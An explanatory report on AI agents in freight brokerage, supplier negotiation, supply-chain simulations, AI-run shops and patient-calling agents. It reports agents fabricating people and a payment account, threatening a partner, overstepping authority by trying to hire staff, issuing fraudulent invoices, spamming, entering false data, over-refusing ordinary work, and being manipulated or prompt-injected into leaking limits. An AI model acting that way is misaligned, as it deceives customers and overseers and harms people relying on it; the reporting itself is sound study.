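In FreightWaves' *The Supreme Court just told every freight broker*, the trucking-safety consultant Rob Carpenter advises brokers to keep a timestamped record of the data they checked and the criteria they applied. He warns that having no documented process is itself evidence against a broker. Software can apply the same criteria to every load and log the result, which a busy employee may not do.

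The same log can also help the plaintiff, whose lawyer will read it to the jury if it shows that the matching software gave price a large weight and safety a small one. A badly chosen threshold would be company policy rather than one employee's lapse, and the software would apply it to every load until someone noticed.

Some brokers already choose carriers using data instead of judgement. Daniel Ilg, who runs a brokerage in Illinois, told Claims Journal that his staff used to have 15,000 to 18,000 carriers to choose from and now have a little over 8,000. They apply fixed criteria based only on government safety data and ignore what they know about a carrier from experience. Ilg made the change because he thinks data will hold up better in court than relationships, not because he thinks half the carriers became unsafe.

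Fixed criteria are easy to automate, so the ruling may speed up the use of agents in carrier selection. Its effect on road safety depends on the data, which the same article describes as unreliable. Previously, an employee who knew that a carrier with a good rating had started hiring badly could avoid it. Under a rule based only on government data, the employee can do this only if the broker lets staff reject carriers that meet the criteria.

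A broker can also become responsible for a driver's negligence by controlling the driver's work, even if it chose the carrier carefully. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes the difficulty of overseeing carriers properly without controlling their work. The Texas plaintiffs also argued that C.H. Robinson was responsible because it controlled the driver's work, and the company replied that it didn't "direct, supervise or control" the driver. An agent that calls drivers every hour, changes their appointments and tells them where to go next could make that reply harder to believe. Neither case includes a ruling on that point, and a later section covers responsibility for agents more generally.

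### Walmart's supplier negotiations

A retailer of Walmart's size buys from many thousands of small suppliers, and its buyers don't have time to bargain with most of them, so the old terms carry over. Martin Rand, co-founder of Pactum, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2021) that the average Fortune 500 company has $240 million tied up in inefficient deals of this kind. Pactum sells a product meant to address this problem, so Rand has an interest in a high estimate.

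People do most of their work before the negotiation starts. According to Chain Store Age, Pactum's analysts first map a "value function", a formula for how much each possible term is worth to Walmart. A chatbot then negotiates with the supplier, and the agreed terms go into Walmart's systems automatically.

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose Walmart buys $100,000 of shelving a year from a small firm and has a cost of capital of 6%. Paying 30 days sooner would cost Walmart about $490 a year and save the supplier, which relies on an overdraft at 15%, about $1,230. If the supplier offers a 1% discount in return, worth $1,000, Walmart comes out about $510 ahead and the supplier about $230 ahead. A buyer who cared only about price, or who always demanded later payment, would miss this deal.

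The buyer can set limits on each term, such as a minimum discount or an earliest payment date, and the software may accept anything within them. People therefore approve a range of contracts in advance. C.H. Robinson's account teams do something similar when they set a pricing strategy, but freight quotes depend on a market that changes by the hour, while a payment term can stay sensible for a year. The remaining danger is a mistake in the formula. If somebody enters Walmart's cost of money as 16% instead of 6%, the software will refuse good deals and accept bad ones with every supplier it contacts, while staying within its limits.

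#### Early results

*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022), a *Harvard Business Review* article co-written by a Walmart manager, describes a pilot in Canada in which software negotiated with 89 suppliers. The software reached agreement with 64% of them, or about 57, in an average of 11 days, and saved 1.5%. If the 1.5% applies only to suppliers that agreed, and the others were of similar size, the saving across all 89 was about 1%.

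Later figures were higher. FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* repeats Pactum's claim that Walmart had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved 3% on average. Rand had told Fortune that "profitability" rose by 2.8% to 6.8% per deal, but that measure may include the value of payment terms as well as lower prices.

Even 1% is a real gain for Walmart from suppliers it would otherwise not have negotiated with. But the gain may not last, because a supplier that expects the chatbot to ask for 3% next year can raise its opening price by 3%.

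FOX Business also reports that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. This is plausible, because the chatbot answers at any hour and a small supplier may never have reached a Walmart buyer by phone. But preferring the chatbot doesn't mean a supplier got good terms. A small firm may accept later payment that it can't afford because it fears losing the account, and the deal will still look like a success in Walmart's figures.

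#### The position in 2026

Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart now uses Pactum at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. In a June interview, the magazine presented the software as working within defined rules and with a full audit trail, and accepted that strategic suppliers and major contracts still need human negotiators. So the division of labour is much as it was in 2021, with the software handling deals too small for people to negotiate.

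Pactum's *Capture savings* says that buyers set the rules, thresholds and escalation themselves. It suggests starting with a pilot of about 150 negotiations. Even if none of them produced a seriously bad contract, by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or 40 bad contracts among 2,000 suppliers.

Pactum also lets a buyer relaunch a negotiation with one click if the supplier declined or never answered. Asking again takes the buyer almost no effort, while the supplier has to read and answer each request. A supplier could even out the effort by getting its own agent.

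### Agents that bargain with agents

Several experiments have tested what happens when both sides use software to negotiate. The largest is *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT. They held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents.

Much of what works in negotiations between people also worked between agents. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, did better on every main measure. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. But some tactics, such as prompt injection, which also threatens claims software, have no human equivalent.

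In a design like Walmart's, if the model's instructions include the worst terms the buyer would accept, a supplier may get the model to reveal them. It is safer to keep the limit in separate code that returns only whether an offer is acceptable. A supplier could still learn something about the limit by making many offers and seeing where the answers change.

Shippers could probe freight quotes in the same way. When an employee ignored 40% of requests, the pricing was hard to study. An agent that answers every request within about 30 seconds, day and night, would let a shipper's software request a thousand slightly different quotes and work out how the pricing responds. C.H. Robinson could limit this by watching for customers who request many quotes but book few loads.

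In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025), models acted for buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models consistently got better deals than others. The agents also made mistakes that a person would rarely make, such as spending more than the buyer's budget or accepting an unreasonable price. Models have improved a great deal since then, which should make such mistakes rarer, but a small supplier with a cheap model may still be at a disadvantage against a large buyer with the best one.

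Agents can also give speed too much weight. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which customers' agents chose among businesses' agents. The models favoured the first proposal they received, giving a fast response 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. If shippers' agents behave this way, a broker that answers in 32 seconds will win loads that a slower rival would have carried for less. The shipper can avoid this by making its agent wait ten minutes and compare all the quotes before accepting one.

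## Tests of agents that order stock and run a shop

C.H. Robinson and Walmart report the time and money their agents save, but not how often the agents make mistakes. Simulations and small shops are better places to look for mistakes, because researchers can replay the same weeks thirty times, or let an agent bankrupt a vending machine business, while spending little on computing and stock.

### The beer game

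In the beer game, a classroom exercise from MIT, four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, the factory decides how much beer to brew, and the others decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. All four players pay to store unsold beer and pay a penalty for orders they can't fill, and the team tries to keep the total cost low. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to each other, and beer typically takes two weeks to arrive.

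In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week until the end. On most teams, the retailer runs short and orders extra, then orders extra again because the first delivery hasn't come. The wholesaler assumes the larger orders will last and orders even more. When the delayed beer finally arrives, everyone has too much. Orders swing more than demand, and the swings grow at each step up the chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

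Some bullwhip occurs even if nobody panics. David Simchi-Levi of MIT and three co-authors quantified it in 2000. Suppose a retailer forecasts demand by averaging the last *p* weeks, and keeps enough beer in stock and on order to cover *L* weeks of forecast demand, where *L* is the lead time. Each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any change in that target. As a new week enters the average and an old one drops out, the target changes by *L*/*p* times the difference between them. So:

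order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × newest week's demand − (*L*/*p*) × demand *p* weeks earlier

If demand in one week doesn't depend on demand in another, the variances of the two terms add up:

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

This is a lower bound because a retailer that also adjusts its safety stock as it goes will vary its orders more.

With a lead time of two weeks and a four-week average, the ratio is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. When demand rises from four cases to eight, this retailer orders ten cases a week for four weeks before settling at eight. Averaging over eight weeks would lower the ratio to about 1.6, but the retailer would respond more slowly to a real rise in demand.

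If all four players forecast this way from the orders they receive, the factory's output varies at least 2.5⁴, or about 39, times as much as customer demand. If they all forecast from customer purchases instead, this minimum falls to 13 times (the formula with *L* = 8, the total lead time). Sharing sales data therefore greatly reduces the bullwhip effect, but the delays still cause some of it.

### AI agents against students

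In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put AI agents in the four roles and compared them with more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates who had played under the same conditions. All four agents in a game ran on the same model. The best combination, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with safeguards and some shared data, had costs up to 67% lower than the student teams'. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) later reported an 80% reduction with Alibaba's Qwen-3 4B, a much smaller model.

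The choice of model mattered most. Costs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini were about twice the students', and replacing it with GPT-5 mini cut them by 70%. The newer models often used an order-up-to rule much like the retailer's above, while the older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders. Two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, failed to give their decision in the required format more than a quarter of the time.

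The researchers also added a coordinating agent that could see the whole chain and pass on selected information, but couldn't place orders. When it shared the current week's customer demand, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini even more, but the stronger models did worse than with current demand alone. Sharing data on stock and on beer already in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This is odd, because human players go wrong largely by forgetting the beer in transit. Long and colleagues call the extra data a distraction, but that describes the result and doesn't really explain it. A firm would have to test what to share with each new model it adopts.

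Earlier research has found that experienced managers do about as well as students at this game, so students are a reasonable human benchmark. A comparison with ordinary inventory software would be more useful. A program that applies an order-up-to formula costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same order for the same numbers. An agent that beats a team of students by 80% may not beat the software a wholesaler already has.

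### The bad runs

Results varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. Long and colleagues had each model play the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical customer demand and instructions. They then tried two remedies on Qwen-3 4B: a cap on total spending and extra training in simulated supply chains.

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 games | Standard deviation as share of average |
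|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The reported savings imply that an average student team's costs were between 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's costs were a third lower on average, but its worst game cost considerably more than the student average. A company that ran one such supply chain would get only one result, which could be as bad as that worst game.

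Because customer demand was the same in every game, the differences had to come from the agents. The retailer's orders barely changed from game to game, but the distributor's and factory's varied widely, and the variation grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". It appeared even when customers bought four cases every week, so the agents had nothing to react to except each other.

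A common way to reduce a model's errors is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. This failed here with both 10 and 100 answers per decision. The models made systematic errors, such as overreacting to unfilled orders, so the most frequent answer was often wrong too.

The spending cap is the simplest kind of authority limit. It worked because the most expensive mistakes were huge orders that agents placed after running out of stock. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the 2026 paper reports that the cap saved Qwen-3 4B 3% in one passage and 22% in another, perhaps because the caps differed. In the more favourable test, the cap was twice the total customer demand over the game, a number no real company knows in advance. If a firm based the cap on last year's sales and demand tripled, the cap would stop the agent from buying enough stock to meet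 it.

Training helped more with average cost, but only when the agents learned from the costs of the whole chain. When each agent was trained only on its own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. That is discouraging for real supply chains, in which the retailer, wholesaler and factory are usually separate companies that don't share their accounts.

Other studies have found similar biases but disagree about how stable the agents are. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that agents in the beer game ordered short-sightedly, as people do, and so produced a bullwhip, but made more stable decisions than human players. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025), the bullwhip appeared among agents with a neutral or cautious attitude to risk, and could shrink or even reverse among risk-seeking ones. Even a line about risk in an agent's instructions might therefore change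 how much a factory produces. *The Collaboration Paradox* (Dhar, 2025) describes a "catastrophic failure mode" in a simulated chain whose agents were supposed to cooperate.

A newer model doesn't guarantee a better result either. The company Happily.ai had Claude Opus 4.8 hand each station's decisions to a separate sub-agent. According to *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, the agents' chain cost 2.6 times as much as the human teams' over the same 32 weeks, and the factory's largest order was ten times real demand. This appears to have been a single game, so it may have been one of the bad runs. The design may also have contributed, since it isolated each decision and gave the sub-agents no feedback from one another.

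### Project Vend's first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a test with real customers who, unlike those in a beer game, could ask for discounts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesalers.

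Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances.

Claudius was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 per six cans, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, adding 45 cents to the price of a citrus fruit.

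Claudius made its largest loss on cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee asked for one as a joke, and other employees then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost, bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Customers also persuaded Claudius to offer discounts and to give away items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

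The agent also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. At the end of March it described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", an Andon Labs employee it had invented. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then sent messages to Anthropic's security team, and its notes described a meeting with them that never took place. Anthropic couldn't establish what had triggered this behavior or why it stopped.

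An invented payment account is a more serious problem for a business than an invented blazer, because a customer who pays into it loses money and the shop's records show only a missing payment.

### A second attempt, with a supervising agent

In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase, in which the shop ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always displayed what the shop had paid for each item. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve purchases, but it could set prices and make promises to customers without approval.

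The results were much better. The business rarely had a losing week, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its estimated waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. This is approval before action, with software as the approver. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of an item. When Claudius asked to be lenient with a customer, Cash approved about eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence"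 all night, until better instructions stopped them.

Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, which weakened this arrangement. If training makes the model too accommodating, a second copy will probably accept the first copy's overly generous decisions. A supervisor model from another company would help only partly, because different models made some of the same errors in Kelly and colleagues' exam. Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that made T-shirts and other branded goods. It had its own job and tools, and didn't review anyone's work.

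The onion contract is the best example of what the supervisor missed. An engineer asked to fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Cash praised the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. A 1958 US law bans onion futures contracts, but neither agent noticed until a colleague told them. Few human shopkeepers would know the law either, but most would hesitate before agreeing to such a contract.

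### What better models and tools fixed

It's hard to say how much of the improvement in Project Vend came from the newer models. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at the same time, and its employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts. Showing the purchase price next to each item probably did much to stop sales at a loss, and would have helped the old model too.

Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, isolates the model's effect on results better because every model gets the same tools. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the deal after agreeing to it, others deliver late or go bankrupt, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A year takes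 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,514.70 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. The record has risen by about $822 a month. The best models keep working at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining or switching suppliers. In simulation, they therefore seem to have largely stopped losing track of long tasks and overpaying suppliers, two of the most basic ways for a shop to fail.

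However, five runs are too few to show much about rare failures. A model that never went bankrupt in five years of simulated trading could still have a true bankruptcy rate as high as 45%, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. Money alone is also an incomplete score, because an agent that ignored every refund request might well earn more than an honest one.

### What persisted

Agents remained easy to manipulate. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the setups from both phases, and PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts that they persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its stock. At Anthropic, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new boss. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive,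 and people had to step in. These tricks need no technical skill, because a customer only has to say something false and the agent does not routinely check it.

The agents also tried to act beyond their authority. After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it wasn't allowed to employ anyone.

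#### A shop and a café

Andon Labs later gave its agents larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, with $100,000 and a three-year lease, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported mistakes in staff schedules and large unnecessary orders within two weeks. The excess stock included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months.

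By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and there is no similar shop with a human manager to compare with this one. Better ordering wouldn't save a shop that sells things people don't want, however. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* that Luna can do the individual tasks but may lack something "more strategic".

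Luna also lost track of an attendance policy it had written, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs had to ask the agent to search its memory for the policy. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, the company's other founder, acknowledged that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. This lapse favoured the worker, but an agent that loses track of a spending rule or a supplier's recall notice could do real damage.

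Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson described these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", but SFGate's reporter wrote that people still approve whatever Luna decides. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. In photos of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. A warehouse robot might carry out a mistaken instruction like this one, which an employee can ignore.

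Andon Labs next opened a café in Stockholm, where its agent showed the same lack of practical sense. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account. The agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches. These orders were too cheap for a spending cap to stop, but the baristas noticed them because they had to find somewhere to put the cans.

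#### Real businesses in late 2026

The newest models have done better at following rules, but not at making a profit. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had three of them start five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for all fifteen. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that the businesses made 12 sales and lost $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of the AI.

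GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that leads Vending-Bench 2, lost the least, $89 on average, but sold nothing. It spent little on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and turned away customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales and lost $203 per business, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon lost $256. Neon did the most without help, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date.

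Three days is far too short to judge a business, and many sound companies lose money on advertising in their first week. The test is more informative about oversight. The most independent agent got things done partly by inventing facts, and the most careful one escalated or refused so often that it hardly ran a business. Neon would have ranked first if the agents had been judged only on how many tasks they completed without a person.

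The instructions also make a large difference. The businesses in Andon Labs' test weren't allowed to contact strangers. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. An employee would know this was fraud without a written rule. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. None of the seven earned anything, and the researchers voided all the invoices.

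### From a fridge to an industrial supply chain

A simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of. The beer game has one product, one supplier per player and fixed prices. An industrial buyer must also deal with minimum orders, full warehouses, promotions, and suppliers who sell their last stock to other customers. The game is also famous, so the models' training data probably describes its jump in demand from four cases to eight. A company could make a fairer test from its own past sales, which are not in any model's training data, but a replay of old sales can't show how suppliers would have reacted to different orders.

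The shops, by contrast, contain plenty of surprises, but they are so small that surprises cost little. The customers in Anthropic's shop were employees who tried to fool the agent for fun and could talk to it all day. A manufacturer's agent would hear from fewer people, though they might have far more to gain from fooling it. Large companies also have defences that a small office shop lacks, such as software that pays an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery. Project Vend may therefore exaggerate some risks, particularly from customers who invent discounts.

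Neither kind of test shows much about what happens when many companies use the same model. The four beer-game agents shared a model, but they ran a single supply chain, with no rivals competing for the same beer. Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons. If a port closed and fifty importers' agents all doubled their orders, suppliers would see a surge in orders without any matching rise in consumer demand.

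The number of decisions is perhaps the largest difference. Thirty beer games of 25 weeks involve 3,000 orders, while a retailer that reorders 50,000 products every week places 2.6 million orders a year. If an agent made an absurd order once in 10,000 times, the retailer would get about 260 of them a year, but there is a 74% chance that 3,000 independent orders would include none. A retailer could look for such errors by letting an agent propose orders for a few months while its existing software kept placing the real ones. Staff would only need to examine the largest differences between the two. This wouldn't reveal a bullwhip, because the agent's orders would never reach a supplier.

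## Telephone agents that follow up patients

Patients hear a telephone agent's advice as soon as it speaks, so a hospital can't test the agent the way a retailer can test an ordering agent, by having it propose orders for months without sending any to a supplier. Developers have tested telephone agents in two other ways. Hippocratic AI, a Californian company whose agents ring patients for hospitals, insurers and drug companies, hired nurses and doctors to play the patients. A Dutch hospital had both a clinician and an agent called Dora ring the same people after cataract surgery.

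### What a nurse's call achieves

An agent should help patients at least as much as the call it replaces. In *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, Du, Anada and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of nurses' calls among 7,091 adults who left 12 hospitals in British Columbia in 2022. Each morning a research assistant randomly selected up to 70 eligible patients for nurses to call about 48 hours after discharge, and the rest received standard care. The nurses asked about symptoms and medicines, whether patients understood their instructions, and whether they had appointments and help at home.

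Patients assigned to a call made 28% fewer emergency visits over the next seven days and 12% fewer over 30 days. Hospital readmissions were also slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance.

The nurses completed calls with only 1,752 of the 3,911 patients assigned to them, or 45%. If the completed calls produced the whole benefit, and the patients reached were otherwise typical, the calls must have cut those patients' emergency visits in the first week by about 63%, which seems too much for one conversation. The nurses also left voicemails with a number to call, which may have helped some of the patients they didn't reach. The two groups may also have differed because allocation depended partly on staffing. The nurses called everybody on days with few discharges and left out more patients when fewer nurses were working.

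In 40% of completed calls, the nurses found at least one gap in a patient's understanding or follow-up care. They then explained the instructions again or referred the patient to another service. An agent is attractive mainly because it isn't limited to 70 patients a day. It could have called all 7,091 patients and kept trying the 2,159 whom the nurses never reached.

### One call from start to finish

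Hippocratic AI offers an agent for patients recovering from pneumonia. Suppose a 74-year-old patient, Ruth, goes home on a Monday. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's researchers, describes most of the steps that would follow.

The hospital first decides which patients to call. Software can take the day's discharges from the health records, as in British Columbia, and remove patients the agent shouldn't handle. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* excludes hospice care, mental health disorders and children under two. The hospital also decides which answers should go to a nurse. At WellSpan Health, a hospital group in Pennsylvania and Maryland, frontline staff reviewed test conversations and helped design these escalation routes.

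On Wednesday, the agent calls Ruth. It has to confirm her identity before it mentions pneumonia, because her son might have answered. It then asks about her breathing, her antibiotics and her inhaler. Speech recognition turns her answers into text. If an answer is unclear, the agent asks again, and it reads back details where a small error matters, such as a drug name or a date.

Ruth mentions that she has started taking a cold remedy. A specialist model checks whether people with her condition should avoid it and guides the agent's reply. The agent can give advice of this kind, but it may not diagnose or prescribe. (The next section covers a system in Utah that does renew prescriptions.)

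If Ruth says she is breathless while sitting still, the agent should transfer her to a nurse during the call. Less urgent concerns go to a person for review within 24 hours. If nothing is wrong, the agent might book a check-up, and a separate program then checks in the scheduling system whether the booking exists.

Finally, one model fills in a form for Ruth's record, and another checks the form against the transcript of the whole call. In late 2025, reviewers checked a 2.5% sample of live calls and had to correct the form in about one in 200 of them. They traced 60% of those cases to speech recognition or software setup, and the rest to the form-filling model.

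A person therefore reviews most calls only in the audit afterwards, if at all. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, writes in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that over 95% of patient calls run on "auto-pilot".

### Models that check the model

In version 4 of Polaris, Hippocratic AI's system, one main model holds the conversation and more than 30 supervisor models check it. Each supervisor has a narrow task, such as identifying a medicine, spotting an overdose or deciding whether to escalate. Some guide the main model as it talks. Others take longer, and the system waits for their results before taking a sensitive action. Version 6 also has 142 "production monitors".

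The system uses supervisors because a single model tends to lose track of details in a long conversation. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the main model alone made escalation errors 7.4% of the time and medication errors 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.07% and 0.01% with the supervisors. If those figures are right, the supervisors prevent most of these errors. Giving each supervisor a narrow job probably helps. In Anthropic's shop, by contrast, the supervising agent ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and also tended to make overly generous decisions.

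But the supervisors all depend on the same speech recognition, and its error rate for medical terms was 7.3% both with and without the supervisors. Hippocratic AI lists hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, among the pairs that cause trouble most often. If the software transcribes the wrong one, every supervisor may approve advice that is correct for a drug Ruth doesn't take. A reviewer who reads only the transcript would miss the error too, so somebody has to listen to the recording to find it.

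### Who graded the test calls

The main safety evidence is a 2025 preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. In it, 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians made about 307,000 calls to four successive versions of the agent. Hippocratic AI, the company under test, hired and paid the clinicians who graded its agent.

That doesn't make the grades wrong, and probably nobody else would have paid for 300,000 calls. A more serious weakness is that the grading relied on the clinician making each call to notice errors. If the clinician flagged a problem, the company's nurses judged how serious it was, and physicians settled the difficult cases. If the clinician missed a wrong dose, nobody else checked, and the call presumably counted as correct.

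The graders sorted wrong advice by the harm it could have caused, since nobody on these calls was actually ill. Mukherjee and colleagues give these results:

| Grade | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
| Wrong, no harm | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
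| Severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Death | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The table omits the number of calls for every column. The last column is surprising because it implies that nurses and doctors give wrong advice almost one time in five. That figure would be much more informative if readers knew how many clinicians took part and whether they could see the patient's records, as the agent could.

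The company's figures are also inconsistent. In the preprint, Polaris 1.0 gave correct advice 96.79% of the time, with a severe-harm rate of 0.06%. Those figures imply that severe errors became more common in version 2.0 even as overall accuracy improved, but the company's later figures show severe errors falling by two-thirds.

Mukherjee and colleagues elsewhere put the accuracy of the final version in the preprint at 99.58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.53% to 99.63%. An interval that narrow implies that the figure was based on about 64,000 calls.

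### What "zero severe harm" supports

Suppose the testers had made 300,000 calls to one version and found no severe errors. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. That rate would produce 2,000 severe errors in 200 million comparable calls.

The actual evidence is weaker, because the testers found severe errors in earlier versions, and calls testing those versions can't count as evidence that a later one is safe. With 64,000 calls, the upper limit on the rate of severe errors is about 1 in 21,000, or more than 9,000 in 200 million calls. The true number could be far lower.

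The figure of 200 million also calls for caution because it counts patient "interactions", which seem to be smaller units than calls. Hippocratic AI claimed more than 200 million interactions for Polaris 5.0 and now claims 323 million, but it doesn't seem to define the term. Mukherjee and colleagues report 115 million interactions and "more than 10 million real patient calls", which suggests about 11 interactions per call. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris Safety* mentions 7 million clinical calls. For 10 million calls, the two limits correspond to 100 and about 470 severe errors.

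Real calls can also be harder or easier than test calls. A nurse who plays a patient speaks clearly and knows which symptoms matter, while Ruth may be hard of hearing, have the television on, or think a swollen leg isn't worth mentioning. But testers may try to make the agent fail, and many real calls are flu vaccination reminders in which little can go wrong. Each new version also needs its own evidence, and the company has gone from Polaris 3.0 to 6.0 since the spring of 2025.

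The largest difference between test calls and calls to real patients is who would notice a mistake. A clinician on a test call knows the right answer. If the agent reassures a real patient who then goes to another hospital with sepsis, the staff there may never hear about the call.

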